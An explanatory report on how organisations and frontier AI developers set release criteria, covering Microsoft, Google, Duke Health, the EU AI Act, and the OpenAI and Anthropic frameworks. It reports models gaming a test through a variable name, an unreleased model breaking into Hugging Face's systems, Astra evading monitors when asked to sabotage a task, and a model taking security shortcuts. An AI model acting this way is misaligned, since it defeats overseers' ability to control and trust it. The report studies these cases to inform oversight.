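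The form of evidence matters because "we tested it" and a full set of logs can both fill the same checklist box. It matters more when an AI model grades the tests. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes tests in which one model plays a hostile user and another judges the system's replies. Microsoft compares the judge's verdicts with people's and adjusts the judge's instructions accordingly. Its researchers have since found that common measures of this kind can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. The retailer can avoid this problem by counting the refunds in a test copy of its payment system instead of using a judge.

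A pass mark should reflect how bad the harm would be. When Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1, which makes pictures from text, it found that the model sometimes added children nobody had asked for, for example when the request was "People jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive because a bad picture could do such serious harm to children, though they knew the filter would also stop some harmless pictures.

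A review date gives the organisation a chance to remove an item. If nobody recorded the reason for an item, nobody can tell whether that reason still holds, and the safest choice for any individual is to leave the item on the list.

### How Google limits the growth of its list

Google counts any new code that makes an externally visible change as a launch, and sometimes has 70 in a week. A checklist question that takes each team an hour to answer would then take up to 70 hours a week in total. Google also found that engineers tend to sidestep a process that seems burdensome or pointless, especially when they are already late.

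Google once required a vice president to approve new questions on its checklist. It later adopted guidelines under which every instruction must be concrete, practical and reasonable for developers to carry out. Launch engineers make small corrections all the time. Once or twice a year, one of them checks the whole list for obsolete items, such as those that refer to a replaced internal system, then works with specialists to update whole sections.

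Shared software allowed some of the largest cuts to Google's checklist. The checklist once had long sections on rate limiting, which stops any one user from flooding a service with requests. After Google built a common system for this, a single instruction to use it could replace those sections. Google also has a simplified process for routine launches, such as offering an existing product in another country.

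Kirsch (2017) explained in the talk *Reliable Launches at Scale* that a common checklist had helped make launch review results reproducible. Google later turned the list into a self-service tool, which other teams reused.

Asking for a past disaster works well for reliability, because people notice when a service goes down. It works less well for harms that people rarely report. If the retailer's assistant wrongly refused refunds to customers who write in Polish, most of them might give up, and the retailer would have no disaster to cite as a reason to compare the assistant's performance across languages. An organisation that follows Google's rule needs to look for such failures.

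### How Microsoft sorts its products

Google relies on experienced engineers to fit the process to each launch, whereas Microsoft relies more on rules to sort items. Its Responsible AI Standard is a company-wide policy that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite over the past year.

The Standard has core requirements for each of three layers. From bottom to top, these are models, platform services that developers use to build agents (such as Foundry Agent Service), and applications (such as the Copilot assistants). Every new application has to meet the core requirements for its layer, whatever it does.

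Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as agents, the most capable "frontier" models and sensitive interactions. The sensitive interactions category covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them across sessions. Teams must use techniques to prevent these systems from behaving as though they were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young users get additional safeguards.

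The first core requirement for every layer is to "know" the technology by working out which capabilities and uses need further assessment. An employee answers a small set of fact-based questions, and the software routes the product to the relevant requirements. Microsoft does not list the questions in its account of the process. Factual questions help because a team asked "Is this system high-risk?" has an incentive to answer no, whereas a colleague can check the answer to a question such as "Can this system send an email by itself?"

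Organisations that use scenario requirements rely less on risk tiers than many others do. Each product gets only the sets of requirements that its own features trigger. If an organisation instead uses three tiers and asks whether a product can move money, whether it gives health advice and whether it remembers users, there are eight possible combinations of answers, so it has to put different kinds of product in the same tier. A refund agent and a health chatbot might both be "high risk", and the refund agent would then need a review by doctors. However, with scenario requirements almost every product has a slightly different list, which makes it harder for a manager to notice a missing item.

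Tiers are still useful for deciding how much independent scrutiny a system needs. Microsoft's product teams generally red-team their own products unless they are designated high-risk, and the results form part of a launch readiness assessment. An AI Red Team independent of the product teams tests the high-risk ones.

Microsoft also has a further review for what it calls Sensitive Uses. Its Office of Responsible AI advises on a system if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria:

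- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a system that gives safety alerts in industrial workplaces.
- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, for example through cameras in public places that discourage people from assembling.

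Microsoft checks whether a use is restricted before it reviews another company's AI application for deployment. If the use falls into a restricted category, the deployment cannot proceed.

Microsoft's published criteria don't fully explain which products get a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft writes that Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, qualified because of its agentic capabilities, but none of the three criteria mentions agents. Perhaps reviewers thought an agent with access to someone's email could cause one of the listed harms. More than 30% of recent Sensitive Use cases involved agents or similar autonomy, so a team building an agent should probably expect a review.

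### What Microsoft's figures leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten per working day. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, nearly 30% of which were custom systems for particular customers. That is about a quarter of the roughly 1,900 cases it has processed since 2019, so the workload is growing quickly.

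These figures measure how much reviewing Microsoft did. In its account of the release process, Microsoft doesn't give the number of releases that the reviews stopped, delayed or changed. Without that number, and some idea of how many blocked products were sound, an outsider can't estimate how well the reviews work or how often they block sound products. In one passage Microsoft also describes the 2,500 cases as ones that teams submitted to receive expert guidance, which may be only advisory.

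The case studies give more detail, but few numbers. Before releasing Cowork, the team tested whether it would produce harmful material, whether hidden instructions in a document could hijack it, and whether it stuck to its task. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but doesn't give the scores, the pass marks or the baseline. It describes the safeguards more clearly. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions, and it can access only data that the user can already open.

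One case study describes an item that can stop a release. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a web agent that answers customers' questions about products and prices, runs automated tests of safety and of whether answers are grounded in source material. It halts deployment if the agent misses the "quality bars". Microsoft doesn't publish these bars, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

The evidence for a system can also limit who can use it. Copilot Health answers questions using people's health records and data from devices such as fitness trackers. More than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, evaluated it. In May 2026, Microsoft released it to selected US users aged 18 and over, matching the demographics of the people in its pre-release research. Extending it to teenagers would need new research.

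### Checkpoints in a hospital

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, reviews clinical algorithms through a programme called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight. It has checkpoints across four successive stages: design, selection or development; testing; demonstration; and deployment.

The trigger for registration is deliberately broad. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including formulas and rules that doctors agreed on among themselves, with no machine learning. Because the trigger is based on the effect on patients, the hospital doesn't have to argue about whether a scoring formula counts as AI. Including formulas also makes sense because a wrong formula can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong model can.

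Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team can bring to a checkpoint, including a training plan, screenshots of the interface, and a fact sheet with instructions for the tool's users. The team should also document any change that might affect how regulators treat the tool, such as a new recommended threshold for sending an alert. For example, lowering the threshold from a 20% risk to a 10% risk would send nurses more alerts, even though the model is the same.

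Duke describes these documents as "potential supportive evidence", so its review committee must judge whether a team has provided enough. The committee may also require a protocol approved by an ethics board before clinical use. The review is therefore a stricter requirement than any particular document on the list. This flexibility suits a hospital, because a tool that reads scans needs different evidence from one that predicts missed appointments, but it makes the outcome depend on who is on the committee.

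The published figures on Duke's programme are old. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reported that the programme was managing 52 models and had started adding them in January 2021. Like Microsoft's totals, this figure measures the programme's size, not how often a checkpoint stopped a tool.

### When the organisation isn't ready

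A system can pass its tests and still be unfit for release because the organisation receiving it isn't prepared. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two such cases in a large public school system.

One system estimates children's body measurements from ordinary photographs so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Expanding the data collection to more schools took over six months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The system has since run in about a dozen schools. A wider release requires more representative data, people to refer the children to, and a legal basis for sharing health-related information.

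The other system analyses recordings of children reading aloud, to find those at risk of falling behind. Reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a comparison with existing screening, and rules to prevent stigmatising labels. Most of these conditions concern the school, so a better model wouldn't have met them.

Legara and colleagues sort shortcomings into those that should block a deployment, those that should restrict it to a pilot, and those that only need monitoring. For example, if it is unclear whether sharing the data is legal, the project may have to stop. If too few staff have had training, a small pilot with tighter safeguards may be reasonable. Allowing pilots avoids blocking some deployments unnecessarily, because a shortcoming that would matter in a thousand schools may be manageable in ten. But it also means a team that has missed a requirement can ask for a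 pilot instead. Legara and colleagues set no general cutoffs, and two cases from one school system are too few to derive any.

### What EU law requires before sale

The European Union's AI Act makes a list of this kind legally binding for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

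The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must have systems for managing risk and quality before it sells a high-risk system. *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*, by the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, explains that the provider must also ensure that the data are of good quality, that people can oversee the system and that its results are accurate enough. *Article 16*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provider's duties, includes a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and comply with the registration rules.

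The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online text of the Act's rules on managing risk, also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already defined. A provider can't run the test first and then choose a threshold just below the score. The law doesn't set a number and only requires the threshold to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so two companies selling similar tools for sorting job applications could choose different ones.

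Technical standards were supposed to fill in some of this detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists that delay among the reasons for amending the AI Act, along with slow progress in setting up national bodies and procedures for assessment. Without the amendment, the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III would have applied from August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates now in force.

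| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but as of December 2026 its requirements for tools that screen job applicants are still a year away. Until then, a company can sell a new screening tool in the EU without a conformity assessment under the Act, though it would be unwise to build one that couldn't pass.

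The ban that began this month makes safeguards compulsory for some releases. It covers systems made to generate the forbidden material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it. A company with a general image generator may therefore need filters or similar measures before releasing it in the EU. The amending regulation treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the required standard will rise as filters improve.

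The same regulation narrows one trigger for high-risk status. An AI component in a regulated product has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance don't count. This spares many harmless features a costly procedure, but it also makes the classification depend on the provider's description of the component's purpose, in which the provider has a financial interest.

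### Release criteria for agents

Checklists for agents need some extra items, because an agent can do harm on the way to a correct answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends judging an agent by its "trajectory", the record of its reasoning, its tool use and the results. The refund assistant might pay the right amount to the right customer without having looked up the order. It would pass a test of the final result, but might then refund the next customer for something they never bought.

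Huo and colleagues list five things an organisation should do before releasing an agent. First, it sets up a system for recording trajectories, because without one nobody can work out later why the agent failed. Second, specialists read a sample of trajectories to study how agents fail in this line of work. Third, the organisation defines acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance. Fourth, it runs the whole workflow in a realistic copy of the live environment and checks both the agent's answers and which files and records it changed. Finally, it decides which of the agent's decisions a person must review and prepares a procedure for rolling the agent back.

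Because agents vary from one run to the next, Huo and colleagues recommend setting criteria over many runs. The retailer could require the assistant to read the order record before paying in at least 990 of 1,000 test runs. For human review, it could have staff approve refunds between £50 and £100 beforehand and check a sample of the smaller ones each week. (Both rules are invented.)

The checklist has no pass marks. Its items are questions such as whether the team has defined acceptance criteria, and a team with very low criteria could truthfully answer yes. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered qualities such as security, privacy and performance. An organisation that adopts the five items should therefore set its own pass marks, particularly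 for security.

### Routing the refund assistant

The retailer can now sort its assistant the way Microsoft sorts its products. The questions below are invented but follow Microsoft's categories and EU law.

| Question | Answer | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a model, a platform service or an application? | An application, built on another company's model | Accuracy test, privacy review, named on-call owner |
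| Can it take actions by itself? | Yes, it pays refunds of up to £100 | Test against malicious instructions, refund cap, rehearsed rollback, record of every action |
| Does it hold open-ended conversations and remember customers between them? | No | Nothing |
| Could it seriously affect anyone's legal status, life opportunities, safety or human rights? | No | Nothing |
| Does it talk directly to people in the EU? | Yes | A notice that the customer is talking to an AI |
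| Does it have a high-risk use under EU law? | No | Nothing |

Six of the retailer's eight original items become required. The comparison across languages and the written documentation remain optional because no answer requires them. The routing also adds two items the retailer had missed, the record of actions and the notice to customers. The notice is mandatory, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the recent delay doesn't apply to the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people.

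The fourth answer is the most debatable. Losing a £60 refund won't usually change someone's life, so the assistant seems to fall outside Microsoft's three criteria. But Cowork's agentic capabilities were enough to prompt a Sensitive Use review, and the refund assistant is agentic too. A cautious retailer would ask someone outside the team to review the assistant.

The answers can also change after release. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments. The assistant would then be assessing people's credit, which is a high-risk use in the EU. From 2 December 2027, the retailer would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment, so the document that was optional for refunds would become compulsory. If the retailer gave the assistant a memory of past conversations, the third answer might change as well. The team should answer the questions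 again whenever it adds a feature.

Even factual questions need careful wording. A team in a hurry might answer "no" when asked whether its assistant can pay refunds, because the payment system pays them and the assistant only requests them. It would be safer to ask whether anything the assistant writes can cause money to move without a person's approval.

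## Safeguards that frontier AI developers require before release

The retailer knows what its assistant is for, so it can base its requirements on that use. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't do this, because millions of customers will decide how to use it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, therefore base many of their requirements on what a model can do. For example, a developer must have safeguards against biological weapons misuse before release only if tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make such a weapon.

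Such a rule requires safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. A company can write the rule years before it has such a model, when no launch date depends on the decision. But the rule works only if the company can tell when a model has reached the threshold and follows the rule even when doing so is expensive.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

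### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical threshold.

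| Area | A model is High if it can | What High requires | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
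| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automate AI research |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, so safeguards against misalignment have to work even when no user intends harm. Security controls protect the model and the company's systems, for example by preventing theft of the model.

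OpenAI may finish training a model that reaches High capability, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because the model could do serious damage from inside the company. In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what those development safeguards should be, and its rule in all three areas was to halt further development until it had.

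Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the scores with "indicative thresholds" that they set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it can't block a release by itself. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

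OpenAI lists examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. It requires safeguards to make the risk sufficiently small, and the group and the leadership judge whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI tells its staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but outsiders who can't see those thresholds can't check a release against them.

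### Measuring whether a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for a model released in September, shows how staff use indicative thresholds. Four tests check whether Astra has the laboratory skills that might make it High in biology. The threshold for the two protocol tests and the virology test is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the test of hands-on knowledge, the threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

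| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. This reversed the result of the hands-on knowledge test. If OpenAI had used the raw scores, better safety training would have made Astra look less capable and could have helped keep it below the threshold at which safeguards are required.

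Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, without using a formula to reach that decision. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because recent models may score too well for the results to be informative.

The evidence about Critical capability in biology is weaker. Astra fell short of the thresholds on four newer tests, which involve predictions such as how a small change to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI says most of these thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired an earlier test after finding problems, including that some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to infer how many options were correct.

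Some uncertainty is inevitable, since nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon. The uncertainty matters less if a company treats doubtful cases as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did here. But safeguards that the model may not need will then block more legitimate questions from researchers.

### When a rival has no safeguards

OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

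The argument for such a clause is that safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can use another company's model instead. In the earlier formula, the loss that OpenAI avoids by requiring safeguards shrinks, while the burden on honest users stays the same. The argument against it is that the least careful company can then influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but if the rival has no safeguards, even weak ones would meet that requirement. The main limit is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition holds.

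Rivals can also affect a decision without OpenAI using this clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release, and OpenAI might not have to announce the adjustment.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, which covered hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI treated a model as High capability in cybersecurity for the first time because it couldn't rule that level out. It didn't consider the results proof of High capability,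 since the simulated network had no active defenders and the other tests were also limited.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating made safeguards against misalignment compulsory and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

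The Midas Project's reading is more natural. The framework's table lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use among the requirements for a High cybersecurity rating, with no exception and no mention of autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy is in the next column, which explains the risk. OpenAI can cite that phrase to argue that a safeguard is needed only where the risk it addresses exists.

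In another table, a suggested response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any area. This requirement might apply to every such model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. The first table also links the disputed safeguards to large-scale internal use, so how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model may matter more than its public release.

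OpenAI also treated the two capabilities differently when it was unsure. It applied the safeguards against misuse without definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. The framework had no rule for cases where OpenAI couldn't tell. A clearer entry would name both capabilities in the trigger, if both are necessary, and include a default for doubtful cases.

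### How California makes a company's own rules binding

The dispute had legal consequences because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

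SB 53 therefore turns a company's promise into a legal duty. A company could be fined for leaving out safeguards against misalignment that it had promised, but leaving them out would not break its framework if it had never promised them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law sets a low bar because a company can choose its plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by rewriting the entry in question before the launch.

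If a state can enforce a company's promises, the company has a reason to make them vague or easy to keep. A precise requirement is more useful to the staff who follow it, but it also makes a violation easier to prove. A company may be able to narrow the set of promises a state can enforce by writing a separate document to comply with the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

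Penalties under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, and as of December 2026 the state does not appear to have announced any action. There is no official answer yet on who was right, but the law has given outsiders a reason to read these frameworks closely and companies a reason to respond to those outsiders.

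Some people object to the cost of binding requirements. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) in August argued that staff, monitoring technology and review committees slow development and are harder for small companies to afford. The rules could therefore protect OpenAI from competition. This argument is stronger against extending such duties to every developer than against SB 53, which applies to major companies.

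### Astra's pause and release

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security controls and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also told the White House it would delay the release.

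Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the company's response to both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

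The two-week pause is only partial evidence that a written threshold can stop a company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave the company time to secure its training systems. A company might well have paused after such an incident without any framework. The delays to Astra's development and release are clearer evidence of the framework's influence, since Astra had no part in the incident.

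OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on what triggers that requirement. If the trigger was a confirmed rating, OpenAI may never have been required to halt, because it already considered the safeguards sufficient when it confirmed the rating. If a serious suspicion was enough, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, but it stopped only part of it and continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion, but the framework leaves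 the same kind of gap that caused the argument in February.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. When OpenAI released Astra 16 days later, it used the April 2025 definition of Critical.

The rating relied heavily on expert judgment. In one test, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used web browser and let it work without advice. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and used them to take control of the computer running the browser. The specialists then realised that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, so they had Astra try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges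 involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Someone who interpreted "many hardened real-world critical systems" more strictly might have rated Astra High, but OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, as it had for biology.

The table lists the main conditions that OpenAI published as met.

| Condition | What OpenAI reported |
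|---|---|
| Protect the model during development | Encryption, tighter access and isolated environments; a pause for work that didn't comply |
| Check alignment before internal use | Tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use |
| Prevent criminals from using it for attacks | Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests designed to get around refusals, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
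| Test the safeguards from outside | Four companies found no way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
| Detect and stop unauthorised actions | Automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools |
| Limit access to the most dangerous skills | Advanced cybersecurity work only for approved users |
| Decide whether the safeguards are sufficient | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the leadership |

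OpenAI calls the alignment tests before internal use "blocking", which matches the definition of a required item. The conditions for public release are harder to assess because, when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient, it published scores such as the 91.5% but not the scores that would have stopped the release. The 91.5% also covers only the model's own refusals, not the filters OpenAI adds, so it probably understates the overall protection.

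OpenAI disclosed some remaining weaknesses. The system card reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. Customer monitoring runs while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. In some software connections, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. In a test that offered shortcuts through the security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

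The safeguards also hinder honest users. Security specialists sometimes need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% with the access given to approved defenders. Approval reduces false blocks without giving everyone the same abilities, but it doesn't help defenders who are still waiting for it. In OpenAI's research, monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

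### Anthropic drops its implied pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had a stricter structure than OpenAI's framework. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached a capability threshold needed the protections of the next level. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

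Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It divides the old requirements and some new ones into four parts, which are binding to different degrees.

| Part of the policy | Example | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Keep at least the current protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Applies whatever rivals do |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Security that can stop a foreign state from stealing a model | Anthropic will try to advance these, but does not promise to meet them alone |
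| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Start ambitious research projects on security | Public goals, with no hard commitment |
| Risk Reports | Assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models every three to six months | Anthropic must publish the report, but a bad result need not stop a release |

A Risk Report is therefore required only in the weakest of the senses described for the retailer's test against malicious instructions. Anthropic must carry out the assessment, but it could conclude that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still release a model if it explained why. If the decision relies partly on a comparison with the risk from other companies' models, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic.

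Anthropic gave up a safety requirement when it changed its threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a new one, which is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If a model reaches the new threshold, Anthropic is committed to pursuing goals in its roadmap, while the strong argument for safety is now a recommendation to the industry.

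Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to pay for very expensive protections or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security in the scheme Anthropic uses.

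The incentive problem applies to every framework of this type, since the company that measures the capability also bears the consequences. Removing the consequences makes honest measurement easier but also makes it matter less. An alternative is to keep the consequences and have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for broad outside review. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for example by promising to work with them.

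Williams and Freund also worry that without the promise of a pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have given everyone else a credible warning. Admitting to high risk in a report and then justifying the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that rivals might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

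Williams and Freund still came to view the new version more favorably as they studied it. Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection, and it has promised to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and that could be dangerous before release. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

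Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's clause is narrower in that it applies only once OpenAI has confirmed that a rival has built or released such a system.

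Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic began with strong future requirements and needed a reason to weaken them. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards in the same circumstances, but companies rarely know exactly what safeguards their rivals have, and when the evidence is unclear, the starting requirements tend to stay in place.

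OpenAI's experience with Astra is modest evidence against Anthropic's argument. Six months after Anthropic gave up its implied pause, OpenAI, a direct competitor, delayed its best model and held back its largest training run while it improved its safeguards. But that delay lasted only weeks, which is much easier for a company to accept than waiting for safeguards that might take years to build, as Anthropic feared.

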